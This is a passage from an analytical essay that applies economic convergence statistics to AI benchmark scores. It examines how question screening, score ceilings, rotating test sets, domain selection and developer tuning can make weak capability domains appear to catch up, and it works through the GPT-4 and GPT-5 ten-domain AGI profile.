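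Friedman's 1992 article discussed a book by Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff, and Jeffrey Williamson's review of it. Williamson had reproduced a chart of 16 industrial countries in which those with lower productivity in 1950 grew faster up to 1979, and wrote that it confirmed the convergence thesis. Friedman replied that it did not. He plotted the same growth rates against productivity in 1979. This is a reverse regression, which regresses each unit's gain on its final level. Japan and the United States still showed convergence, but for the other 14 countries the slope was positive and not statistically significant.

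Friedman nevertheless took this as support for convergence, and the algebra explains why. Let c be the slope of the reverse regression:

c = 1 − Cov(initial, final) / Var(final)

If the spread has not changed, c is equal in size to b and opposite in sign. In the numerical example, b is −0.4 and c is +0.4. A steep negative b together with a c close to zero therefore indicates that the spread has shrunk. As long as the covariance is positive, the two slopes give the exact change in the variance:

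Var(final) / Var(initial) = (1 + b) / (1 − c)

This formula requires levels and gains to be on the same scale. Friedman's chart plotted percentage growth rates against productivity in dollars, so it illustrates his reasoning only roughly. Still, its weak positive slope was much smaller than he would have expected from regression to the mean alone.

Bliss (1999), in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*, dismissed Friedman's argument that a reverse regression is informative about sigma-convergence. Cannon and Duck (2000) replied in a note with the same title that the dismissal was a mistake. The algebra supports Cannon and Duck. If c is negative, the covariance is larger than the final variance, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can happen only if the spread has fallen. A positive c, like a negative b, doesn't by itself show whether the spread has fallen.

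The book by Baumol and his co-authors also contained better evidence, the decline in the coefficient of variation across the 16 countries, which Friedman recognised as Hotelling's real test. He concluded that the convergence thesis appeared to be correct, although some of the evidence for it was faulty. Baumol's original regression for 1870 to 1979 can also serve as evidence of convergence if its R² is used along with its slope. With a b of about −0.82 over the 109 years and an R² of 0.88, the variance formula gives a final variance of roughly an eighth of the initial one.

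Quah, by contrast, looked directly at the distribution of world incomes and found that countries' incomes tended to diverge. Showing that an argument commits Galton's fallacy therefore doesn't settle whether a population is converging. If a claim that AI is becoming less jagged rests only on fast gains in weak domains, a critic can fairly reject the argument, but the claim may still be true.

The economic historian Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that Hotelling's test, which compares variances, assumes the same amount of measurement error or transitory variation at both dates. Improvements in the data might explain a significant part of the decline in the countries' spread before 1940, though Friedman thought the problem was probably minor after the Second World War. DeLong's complaint about errors in Baumol's 1870 figures therefore applies to the variance test as well as the slope.

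Suppose the true variance across domains stays at 100 while better testing reduces the error variance from 50 to 25. The standard deviation of the measured scores falls from 12.2 to 11.2, which looks like sigma-convergence even though the true spread has not changed. The error in a percentage score also depends on the score. On a test of 100 randomly chosen questions, the standard error is 3 points at a score of 10% or 90% and 5 points at 50%. Measurement error will therefore change as AI systems improve, even if the tests stay the same length. An analyst who can estimate the error variance at each date should subtract it from the measured variance before comparing dates.

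Bliss observes that Friedman and Quah use the name "Galton's fallacy" for different things. Friedman's main concern was that measurement error and transitory factors make measured values differ from the quantities of interest. Quah's was that the slope can be negative while the distribution stays the same, even if the data are perfectly accurate. Evaluators can use longer tests and repeated runs to reduce the spurious catch-up that comes from noise, but this doesn't address Quah's problem.

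## Which features of AI benchmarks make low scorers seem to catch up?

Regression to the mean can make low-scoring domains seem to catch up on any test given twice, and five features of AI benchmarks can add to this effect. Designers keep the questions that models fail, scores have a maximum, and the set of tests in use keeps changing. Analysts see more of the domains that improved, and developers work hardest on tests where their published scores are low. All five can produce a negative slope in the initial-level regression, and most can also distort the standard deviation.

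The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark illustrates several of these features. Test takers must work out the rules and goal of each interactive environment by acting in it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark was released in March 2026, people could solve every environment while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The score for each level depends on how many actions the test taker needs compared with a human baseline, so a low score can reflect slow learning as well as failure. The gain is real, but it doesn't show that AI's capability profile has become more even.

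### Questions kept because models failed them

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions. The designers run it once and keep only the questions it missed, about 800, so its score on the finished test is 0%. If they run the same model again, it will correctly answer about 20% of those questions, which looks like a 20-point improvement.

Stricter screening doesn't remove the effect if the questions are all equally hard. If the designers demand four failures in a row, only about 41% of the candidates survive, but the model still answers 20% of those on a fifth run. The rebound is smaller if the questions differ. Let m be the model's average chance of success across the candidates and v the variance of those chances. After one round of screening, the expected score on a fresh run is

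m − v/(1 − m)

If every question is equally hard for the model, v is zero and the expected score is m, or 20%. If the model always gets the same fifth of the questions right and the rest wrong, v is 0.16 and the expected score is zero, because luck played no part in the first run.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark built this way. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, written mostly by academics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe the screening in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human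 reviewers.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the models used to screen its questions. Models with the same names then scored above zero on the finished test, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. The organisers attribute these scores to noise, since a model can guess correctly on one run and not on another. They chose not to filter out such questions more aggressively, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress".

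Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of HLE and have at least five options each, so guessing on them would add at most 4.8 points to the overall score. The screening selected multiple-choice questions on which models had done worse than chance, so models' scores on those questions should rise towards chance in a new run. Guessing could therefore account for a good part of the lowest launch scores.

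The screening models rebounded by at most 8 points, which can't explain most of the later rise in scores. Texas A&M (2026) reported in February that the most advanced models had reached around 40% to 50%, and Stanford HAI records a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year.

The screening still makes HLE a poor guide to which domains are weak. Mathematics, where AI was already strong, accounts for 41% of its questions. A low launch score on these questions shows only that the designers found mathematical questions that models couldn't answer. An analyst who used them to measure AI's mathematical ability would place one of its strongest subjects near the bottom of the profile, and would later record the rising score as catch-up.

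Selecting questions that models fail probably also favours faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward unless a reviewer spots the mistake. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after researchers checked and revised the questions, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. The models had not changed, so an analyst who took the starting score from the original version and the final score from the corrected one would mistake the repairs for progress.

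An analyst can avoid the spurious rebound by taking the starting level from a fresh run after the screening. HLE's published scores come from such a run. A fresh run removes the effect of luck, but the questions are still ones chosen because models found them hard. A separate test, designed without consulting the models' answers, is a better measure of the level of a whole domain.

Designers can also select a whole test for its difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim for every version of ARC-AGI as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Rerunning the models in March would not have raised their scores much, because the new format was really hard for them. But the designers had looked for a large gap between people and machines, and a gap chosen for its size has more room to shrink than an average one. The research organisation METR notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*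 that some visual puzzle tests may not represent economically valuable work because their designers built them to be harder for AI than for humans.

### Ceilings

Converting scores to log-odds is one way to allow for their upper limit. If p is the share of questions a system answers correctly, its log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)]. They are zero when p is 50%, rise without limit as p approaches 100%, and fall without limit as p approaches 0%.

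In the table, every domain gains 2 units on the log-odds scale.

| Starting scores | Final scores | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 88% | 50% and 98% | 76, then 48 | 4.0 at both dates |
| 2% and 12% | 13% and 50% | 10, then 37 | 1.9 at both dates |

In the first row, the weaker domain gains 38 points and the stronger one 10, so the slope b is −0.37. The standard deviation falls from 38 to 24. Both tests indicate convergence, although the gap in log-odds hasn't changed. Comparing standard deviations instead of gains avoids Galton's fallacy but not this problem.

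The second row shows the opposite distortion. When both domains start near the bottom, the stronger one reaches the steep middle of the curve first, and the gap in points widens. A profile of new, hard tests can therefore appear to diverge for a year or two and then converge as scores approach the maximum, even if every domain improves by the same amount in log-odds throughout.

The gap can even shrink in percentage points while growing in log-odds. If the stronger domain in the first row had reached 99% instead of 98%, the gap would have fallen from 76 to 49 points but grown from 4.0 to 4.6 in log-odds.

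There is some support for an S-shaped relation between ability and scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, scores

σ(α(C − D))

where σ here is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a percentage, and α reflects how widely the tasks on that benchmark vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds are α(C − D), so on a benchmark with twice the α, the same improvement in capability produces twice the gain in log-odds. Log-odds remove the ceiling, but they do not give different tests a common unit.

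Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). If the straight line is right and both tests have the same slope, the domain that went from 12% to 50% really did improve more than the one that went from 88% to 98%, and the gap between them shrank. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether the domains appear to converge, and these data do not show which scale is correct.

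The effective ceiling may also be below 100%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and found that they levelled off at 94% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Faulty questions are one reason a system might stop short of a perfect score. Stanford HAI cites a review that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If one test tops out at 92% and another at 100%, a system that has mastered both will still score 8 points lower on the first.

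An analyst should report an unbounded scale next to the raw scores and say so if the results differ. But log-odds are very sensitive to small differences near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer adds about 0.04 units at 50% but 0.7 at 98%, so a little luck can dominate comparisons near the top. A score of 100%, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup, has no finite log-odds.

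When models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers usually turn to harder questions to reveal the remaining differences between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests another method. The researchers gave AI judges pairs of transcripts showing how different models had solved questions that earlier leading models already got right, then used the comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than it would have been if they had assumed every new model had the average ability of the earlier ones. The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method could help show whether models are still improving in a domain where they already score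 98%, but it isn't yet dependable enough to replace harder tests.

### Tests that enter and leave

Evaluators replace tests that models have solved with new ones on which scores start near zero. Krakauer calls this a "moving battery" because the set of informative benchmarks changes over time. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Many late models have no scores on the early benchmarks, and the late benchmarks did not exist when developers released the early models.

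Each hypothetical test in the table enters at 5%, reaches 60% a year later and 90% the year after that, and then leaves.

| Test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | retired | retired |
| B | 60 | 90 | retired |
| C | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| D | not yet in use | 5 | 60 |
| E | not yet in use | not yet in use | 5 |

Every year, the score on the newest test rises by 55 points and the score on the middle one rises by 30, so the test with the lowest score is always catching up. But the standard deviation of scores on the tests in use is 35.2 in all three years. A yearly report on new benchmarks could describe rapid catch-up indefinitely without the current scores becoming more even.

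An analyst who relied on the same unchanging figure could also miss real convergence. When only tests B and C are compared, the standard deviation falls from 27.5 in the first year to 15 in the second. The gap in log-odds also shrinks, from 3.3 to 1.8, so this isn't only a ceiling effect. Adding test D, which enters at 5%, hides the change. D's score is low because of when its designers introduced it and how hard they made it, not because any ability got worse.

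A fixed panel solves the problem only while its tests remain informative, which may not be long. In the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question separates systems best when its difficulty matches the capability of the best ones. Every leading system gets much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As systems improve, fewer of the panel's questions can distinguish between them.

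One way to extend the series is to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while before retiring the old tests. The overlap lets an analyst estimate how much harder the new test is. Ho and colleagues depend on this kind of overlap, so they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They caution that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. If an analyst set such an estimate when a benchmark launched and never revised it, later models would seem to have improved more than they had.

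The panel should also keep the same setup, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, a bigger difference than many models gain on a benchmark in a year. The adapted setup also moved Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led on the standard setup with 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). March's standard scores should be compared with Astra's 70.3%.

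### Domains chosen by their outcome

DeLong objected that Baumol's sample included only countries that ended up rich, so those that began poor must have grown fastest. Rich countries are more likely to have long statistical records, which is partly why Baumol had data on them. DeLong instead selected countries by how rich they were in 1870, which brought in some that had since fallen behind.

Selecting domains by their final scores distorts both tests. In a hypothetical set of six domains, two start at 20, two at 50 and two at 80. One domain in each pair rises to 90 and the other does not improve. The standard deviation across all six grows from 24.5 to 26.5. An analyst who looks only at the three domains that reached 90 will find gains of 70, 40 and 10 points, a slope of exactly −1 when gains are regressed on starting scores, and a standard deviation that has fallen from 24.5 to zero. These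 three domains would show the same convergence whatever happened in the other three, because they were selected for having the same final score.

In AI, the selection can happen before anyone analyses the scores. METR considers it plausible that designers choose domains likely to see progress in the months after publication, which would make fast progress look more typical than it is. Designers have little incentive to build a test that every system will fail for ten years, and developers and journalists have little reason to return to a test on which scores haven't changed.

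The cost of testing contributes to the same effect. METR observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy for AI systems to improve at through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The tasks that get into the data therefore tend to be ones that systems can improve at more easily. METR adds that the main skills in management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the benchmarks it studied.

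The choice of test can decide whether a domain ranks among the leaders or the laggards. For example, Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed in 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a software simulation of handling objects, but in only 12% of real household tasks.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the domains before they look at the scores, for instance from an existing classification of human abilities or a list of occupations. They then have to keep the same list even if some domains turn out to be dull or difficult to test. They should report a domain without a usable benchmark as missing, because dropping it would treat the measured domains as the whole profile.

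### Effort aimed at published low scores

A low published score gives developers a target. They can train the model on similar problems or adjust the software around it until it handles the format well. Unless the skill carries over to the rest of the domain, the test score rises by more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and random error. The bias includes the effects of test questions leaking into training data and of developers tuning systems to a particular test. The measured gain is then the true gain plus any change in the bias and the error. If developers concentrate on the tests with the lowest scores, the bias grows most in the domains that start lowest, which lowers the slope of gains against starting scores.

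Suppose three domains have true levels of 30, 50 and 70, and their test scores initially match those levels. Each domain then improves by 10 points, while work on the individual tests adds another 20 points to the lowest score, 10 to the middle one and nothing to the highest. The published scores are now 60, 70 and 80. Regressing the gains on the starting scores gives a slope of −0.5, which indicates beta-convergence, and the standard deviation of the scores falls from 16.3 to 8.2, which indicates sigma-convergence. Yet the gaps between the domains' true levels have not changed.

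Ho and colleagues looked for evidence of such optimisation and found little. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which gave them 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. They found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals between two and three months of progress.

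They also split the benchmarks into two random groups many times to see how often a difference this large would arise by chance. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result was not statistically significant. This is good evidence against the idea that most published progress comes from tuning systems to the tests.

The comparison is weaker evidence about catch-up, because with only 19 benchmarks it could easily miss a moderate effect. Reporting a score is also a rough sign of optimisation, since a developer can report a result on a test it never trained for, or train for one it never reports. And the comparison averages over all the benchmarks counted as optimised for, whereas a false appearance of convergence would come from extra effort on the lowest-scoring ones. A large distortion on one or two tests could barely change the average and still change the slope in a profile of ten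 domains.

Using several tests for each domain makes it easier to detect gains that are specific to one test. If a system's score jumps on one vision test but barely moves on three others, the jump probably reflects something about that test. Averaging scores within each domain before comparing domains also prevents a heavily tested domain from counting several times.

At least one of the tests should be unpublished. HLE's organisers keep a private set of questions, and they list separately any models released after the public questions, because the developers of those models could have seen them. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, its developers have probably fitted it to the public questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping benchmark questions secret but making the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them public.

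ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against memorisation because it counts the actions a system takes on its first exposure to an environment, where a memorised solution is of little use. Developers can still train systems on similar environments, and some of the rise since March may reflect such practice. Even if none of it does, the size of the rise does not show whether the spread between domains narrowed. If the other domains in a profile rose from 60% in March to 65% in November, a rise from 1% to 70% turned a 59-point deficit into a 5-point lead. If they rose from 5% to 10%, the same rise turned a 4-point deficit into a 60-point lead, and the profile became far more uneven.

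## What happens when both tests are run on a published AI capability profile?

Both tests require scores for every domain at two dates. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides them for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. The weaker domains gained somewhat more than the stronger ones, but the spread between domains grew. With only ten domains, neither result is statistically distinguishable from no change, and whether the spread rose or fell depends on a single domain.

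### The ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from studies of which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

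| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

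Memory storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it, such as the name of a person introduced the day before. Memory retrieval covers how fluently a system recalls what it has already learned and whether it makes things up.

Each domain score is the sum of points for narrower abilities. In visual processing, GPT-5 earned 2 of 4 points for perception and 2 of 3 for generating images and video, but none for visual reasoning or scanning a complex scene. GPT-4 scored zero in vision and hearing because it could not handle images or sound.

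The framework describes tasks and leaves the grading to people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to give different scores, and they call their equal weights one of many possible choices.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but nobody appears to have published scores for a later model on these ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still built on the ten domains in September 2026, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different classification of abilities.

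Some of GPT-5's low scores probably no longer describe the best models. It scored zero on adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which requires a similar ability. The results below therefore describe only the change from 2023 to 2025.

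### The slope and the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test for either kind of convergence. The figures below are new calculations from their table, using the slope and variance formulas given earlier.

The average score rose from 2.7 to 5.7. GPT-4's scores have a variance of 7.21, and their covariance with the gains is −2.10, so the slope b is −2.10/7.21, or −0.29. For each point that a domain started behind another, it gained about 0.3 points more on average. This is beta-convergence, but starting scores explain only 9% of the variation in gains (R² = 0.09).

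The variance identity then gives

7.21 − 4.20 + 6.80 = 9.81

Catch-up removed 4.20 from the variance, but the unevenness of the gains added 6.80. The standard deviation therefore rose from 2.69 to 3.13, which is sigma-divergence. The 2R² condition gives the same result, since the size of the slope (0.29) exceeds 2R² (0.18). With gains this uneven, the spread would have shrunk only if the slope had been steeper than −0.47.

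The reverse regression of gains on final scores has a slope c of +0.48. If the spread had stayed the same, b and c would have been equal in size. The two slopes give a variance ratio of 0.71/0.52, or 1.36, which matches the rise in variance from 7.21 to 9.81.

GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. These four domains gained 4.25 points on average, against 2.17 for the other six, and this difference produces the negative slope. But the gains were uneven, with reasoning rising by 7 points, memory storage by 0, vision by 4 and hearing by 6. The standard deviation among the four therefore rose from zero to 2.68, about the same as it was across all ten domains for GPT-4. The rise in reasoning removed one weakness but also opened a seven-point gap between reasoning and memory storage.

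### Other measures of spread disagree

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.69 | 3.13 | Wider |
| Interquartile range | 4 | 5 | Wider |
| Median distance from the median | 2.5 | 2.0 | Narrower |
| Coefficient of variation of scores | 0.99 | 0.55 | Narrower |
| Coefficient of variation of errors | 0.37 | 0.73 | Wider |

The coefficient of variation of the scores nearly halved because the average more than doubled while the standard deviation rose by only 17%. Someone arguing that AI is evening out could accurately quote the fall in the coefficient, even though the gaps between domains grew in points.

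The last row shows why that is weak evidence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests reporting the coefficient of variation of error rates across domains when evaluators don't know how often users meet each kind of task. Measured as points lost, GPT-4's average is 7.3 and GPT-5's is 4.3, while each model's standard deviation is the same as for its scores. The coefficient of variation of points lost doubles from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The same profile becomes much more or much less even depending on whether one counts successes or failures. The standard deviation is the same either way, which is a good reason to prefer it for scores with a fixed maximum.

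The standard deviation also has a limitation, because its maximum depends on the average score. If GPT-4's 27 points had been packed into as few domains as possible, with two at 10, one at 7 and the rest at zero, the standard deviation would have reached its maximum of 4.20. For GPT-5's 57 points, the maximum is 4.73. GPT-4's actual standard deviation was 64% of its maximum and GPT-5's was 66%, so by this measure the profile was about as uneven in 2025 as in 2023.

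### Memory storage decides the direction

Memory storage was the only domain in which both models scored zero. Excluding it changes the result from sigma-divergence to very slight sigma-convergence, with the standard deviation falling from 2.67 for the earlier model to 2.62 for the later one. The slope steepens to −0.47 and R² rises to 0.24, so 2R² is 0.48, just above the size of the slope, as sigma-convergence requires.

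No other domain has this effect. Leaving out any of the other nine still gives a rising standard deviation and a negative slope, between −0.14 and −0.41. So the weak beta-convergence remains whichever domain is left out, but sigma-divergence appears only when memory storage is included.

Memory storage should still be included. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current systems, and they compare its absence to amnesia. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 but zero for memory storage would be severely limited. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, its standard deviation would be 3.0, still higher than GPT-4's.

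But the divergence depends on how people grade a single ability, memory storage. If GPT-5 had earned 3 points for it, the standard deviation of its scores would have been 2.68, almost the same as GPT-4's. Developers often work around the missing ability by giving a model a very long text to consult, such as a whole collection of code or the record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory making up for a lack of storage, but a more lenient grader might award a few storage points for it, which could be enough to erase the divergence.

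Smaller disagreements could have the same effect if they all reduced the spread of GPT-5's scores. If another grader took one point off each of GPT-5's three best domains and gave it one point for memory storage, its standard deviation would be 2.58, below GPT-4's 2.69.

The size of the divergence also depends on how the domains are divided. Jolakoski and colleagues list long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability in the theory behind the framework. Averaging the two memory domains into one leaves nine domains, and the standard deviation then rises from 2.66 to 2.88, about half the original increase. If one instead uses the 47 narrower abilities, with each expressed as a percentage of its maximum and weighted by the points it carries, the standard deviation rises from 40.1 to 42.5 percentage points and the slope is −0.36. Both alternatives still show beta-convergence with sigma-divergence,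 but the divergence is smaller.

### Could the rise be due to chance?

The F test, the usual test for a difference between two variances, assumes two unrelated samples. Here the same ten domains appear at both dates, and their scores at the two dates have a correlation of 0.61. E. J. G. Pitman and W. A. Morgan each published a test for a difference in variance between paired samples in 1939.

For every domain, the Pitman-Morgan test takes the sum of the two scores and their difference. Reading and writing, for example, has a sum of 16 and a difference of 4. The covariance between the sums and the differences is

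Cov(final + initial, final − initial) = Var(final) − Var(initial)

because the terms that involve both dates cancel. If the two variances are equal, the sums and differences are uncorrelated. One can therefore test for equal variances by testing whether that correlation, r, is zero:

t = r·√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Across the ten domains, the covariance is 9.81 − 7.21 = 2.60 and r is 0.19. This gives t = 0.55 with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.60, which is the probability of a difference in spread at least this large if the true spread had not changed. With the memory storage domain excluded, t is −0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −1.05 to +0.46, so the data are compatible with strong catch-up or with stronger domains pulling ahead.

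The economist Frank Lichtenberg proposed a variance test in 1994 that uses the ratio of the initial variance to the final one. Martin Carree and Luuk Klomp objected in 1997 that it doesn't account for the correlation between values at the two dates and so misses real convergence too often. They offered alternatives, including a likelihood-ratio test that depends on the same correlation r as the Pitman-Morgan test. On these scores, the likelihood-ratio test also gives a p-value of about 0.60.

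The high p-value is not evidence that the spread stayed the same, because a test on only ten domains could hardly have found a significant increase. At the same correlation between dates, GPT-5's standard deviation would have had to reach about 4.9 for the increase to be significant at the 5% level, but the maximum for a profile totalling 57 points is 4.73. With the observed pattern, a profile would need more than 100 domains for the increase to be significant.

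The p-value is only approximate, because the test assumes that the scores follow bell-shaped distributions, and four of GPT-4's ten scores are exactly zero. What chance means here is also debatable, because nobody drew the ten domains at random from a larger set. If they are all the domains that matter and the scores are right, the spread rose by 0.45 points and there is nothing to test. The test is useful for judging whether the spread would also rise with another reasonable set of domains or another round of grading, and on this evidence it might not.

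### The jaggedness index

A score of 4 in vision and a score of 4 in working memory may not be equally far from what people can do. Google DeepMind researchers addressed this problem in January 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure each score by its distance from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation:

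zᵢ = (xᵢ − human meanᵢ) / human standard deviationᵢ

They then clip the result, replacing any value above C with C and any value below −C with −C, and give C = 3 as an example. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across tasks, and ΔJ is its change from one generation of a model to the next. A negative ΔJ is therefore sigma-convergence on a human scale.

A model can have a J of zero without performing at human level, for example by scoring one human standard deviation below average on every task, or two above average on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Google models on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the visual puzzle set ARC-AGI-1.

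| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| AIME 2025, human scale | – | – | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, human scale | – | – | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| J | – | – | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between them. The weaker task gained 1.49 units and the stronger one 0.30, so J fell by about 0.6. Both tests indicate convergence, but two tasks cannot establish a trend in a whole profile. Morris and colleagues offer the two-task case as a worked example and leave measuring J for real models to future research.

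The example also shows how much J depends on the human baseline. The mathematics figures come from people who sat a selective competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle figures come from a more general group. If a baseline of ordinary adults put both models above the limit of 3 in mathematics, J would still fall, but from 2.01 to 1.27, and Gemini 3 Pro would look considerably more jagged.

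The maximum scores also affect J. A full score of 15 on AIME corresponds to 2.50 on the human scale, and 100% on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47, because people's scores vary more on the puzzles than on the competition, relative to the gap between the human average and the maximum score.

Clipping can reverse the result. Suppose a model's true values on two tasks are 5 and 1, and its successor's are 8 and 2. The value rose more on the stronger task, and the standard deviation rose from 2 to 3. With C = 3, the first model's values become 3 and 1, giving a J of 1, and its successor's values become 3 and 2, giving a J of 0.5. The fall in J indicates a smoother model, even though the gap between the true values has widened from 4 to 6. No value in the Gemini example reaches 3, so clipping did not affect that result. Clipping will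 matter more as models move further beyond human performance in their best domains.

Morris and colleagues' reason for clipping is that the human standard deviation may be close to zero on a task people can barely do, and a single enormous value would then dominate the profile. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th or the 99.9th. They also mention a method based on medians as an alternative. An analyst who uses clipping should at least report how many values it affected and whether the direction of change is the same with a higher limit.

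The ten-domain framework has a similar limit, since a domain's score cannot exceed 10 however far a system surpasses a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that wins Olympiad medals gains nothing there, while any progress in memory or vision still counts. In a note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped create the framework, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 in total by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With at most 5 points missing, the standard deviation across domains cannot exceed 1.5, about half of GPT-5's. Khoja's forecast therefore implies sigma-convergence on this scale, even if the best abilities are by then much further above human level than the weakest.

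### A score that penalizes imbalance

The total of 57 would be the same if GPT-5 had scored 5.7 in every domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up points lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, and proposes a score that falls when a profile is uneven. It uses the generalized mean, which for domain scores sᵢ and an exponent p is

M(p) = [ (1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

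The generalized mean M(p) is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down heavily, at p = −1. For two domains at 80% and 20%, these means are 50%, 40% and 32% respectively. If both domains are at 50%, M(p) is 50% at every p. Fourati's coherence-based score averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, which gives about 40% for the uneven pair and 50% for the even one.

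On the ten domains, GPT-4's coherence-based score is 7% and GPT-5's is 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do.) The coherence-based score rises with the general level of ability as well as with balance, so the increase alone doesn't show that the profile became more even. If a system doubled its score in every domain, its coherence-based score and the standard deviation of its domain scores would both double.

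Dividing the score by the ordinary average removes the effect of the general level. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly even profile. It rises from 0.26 for GPT-4 to 0.41 for GPT-5. Like the coefficient of variation of the scores, the ratio measures proportional gaps, so it can indicate a more balanced profile even while the gaps in points grow.

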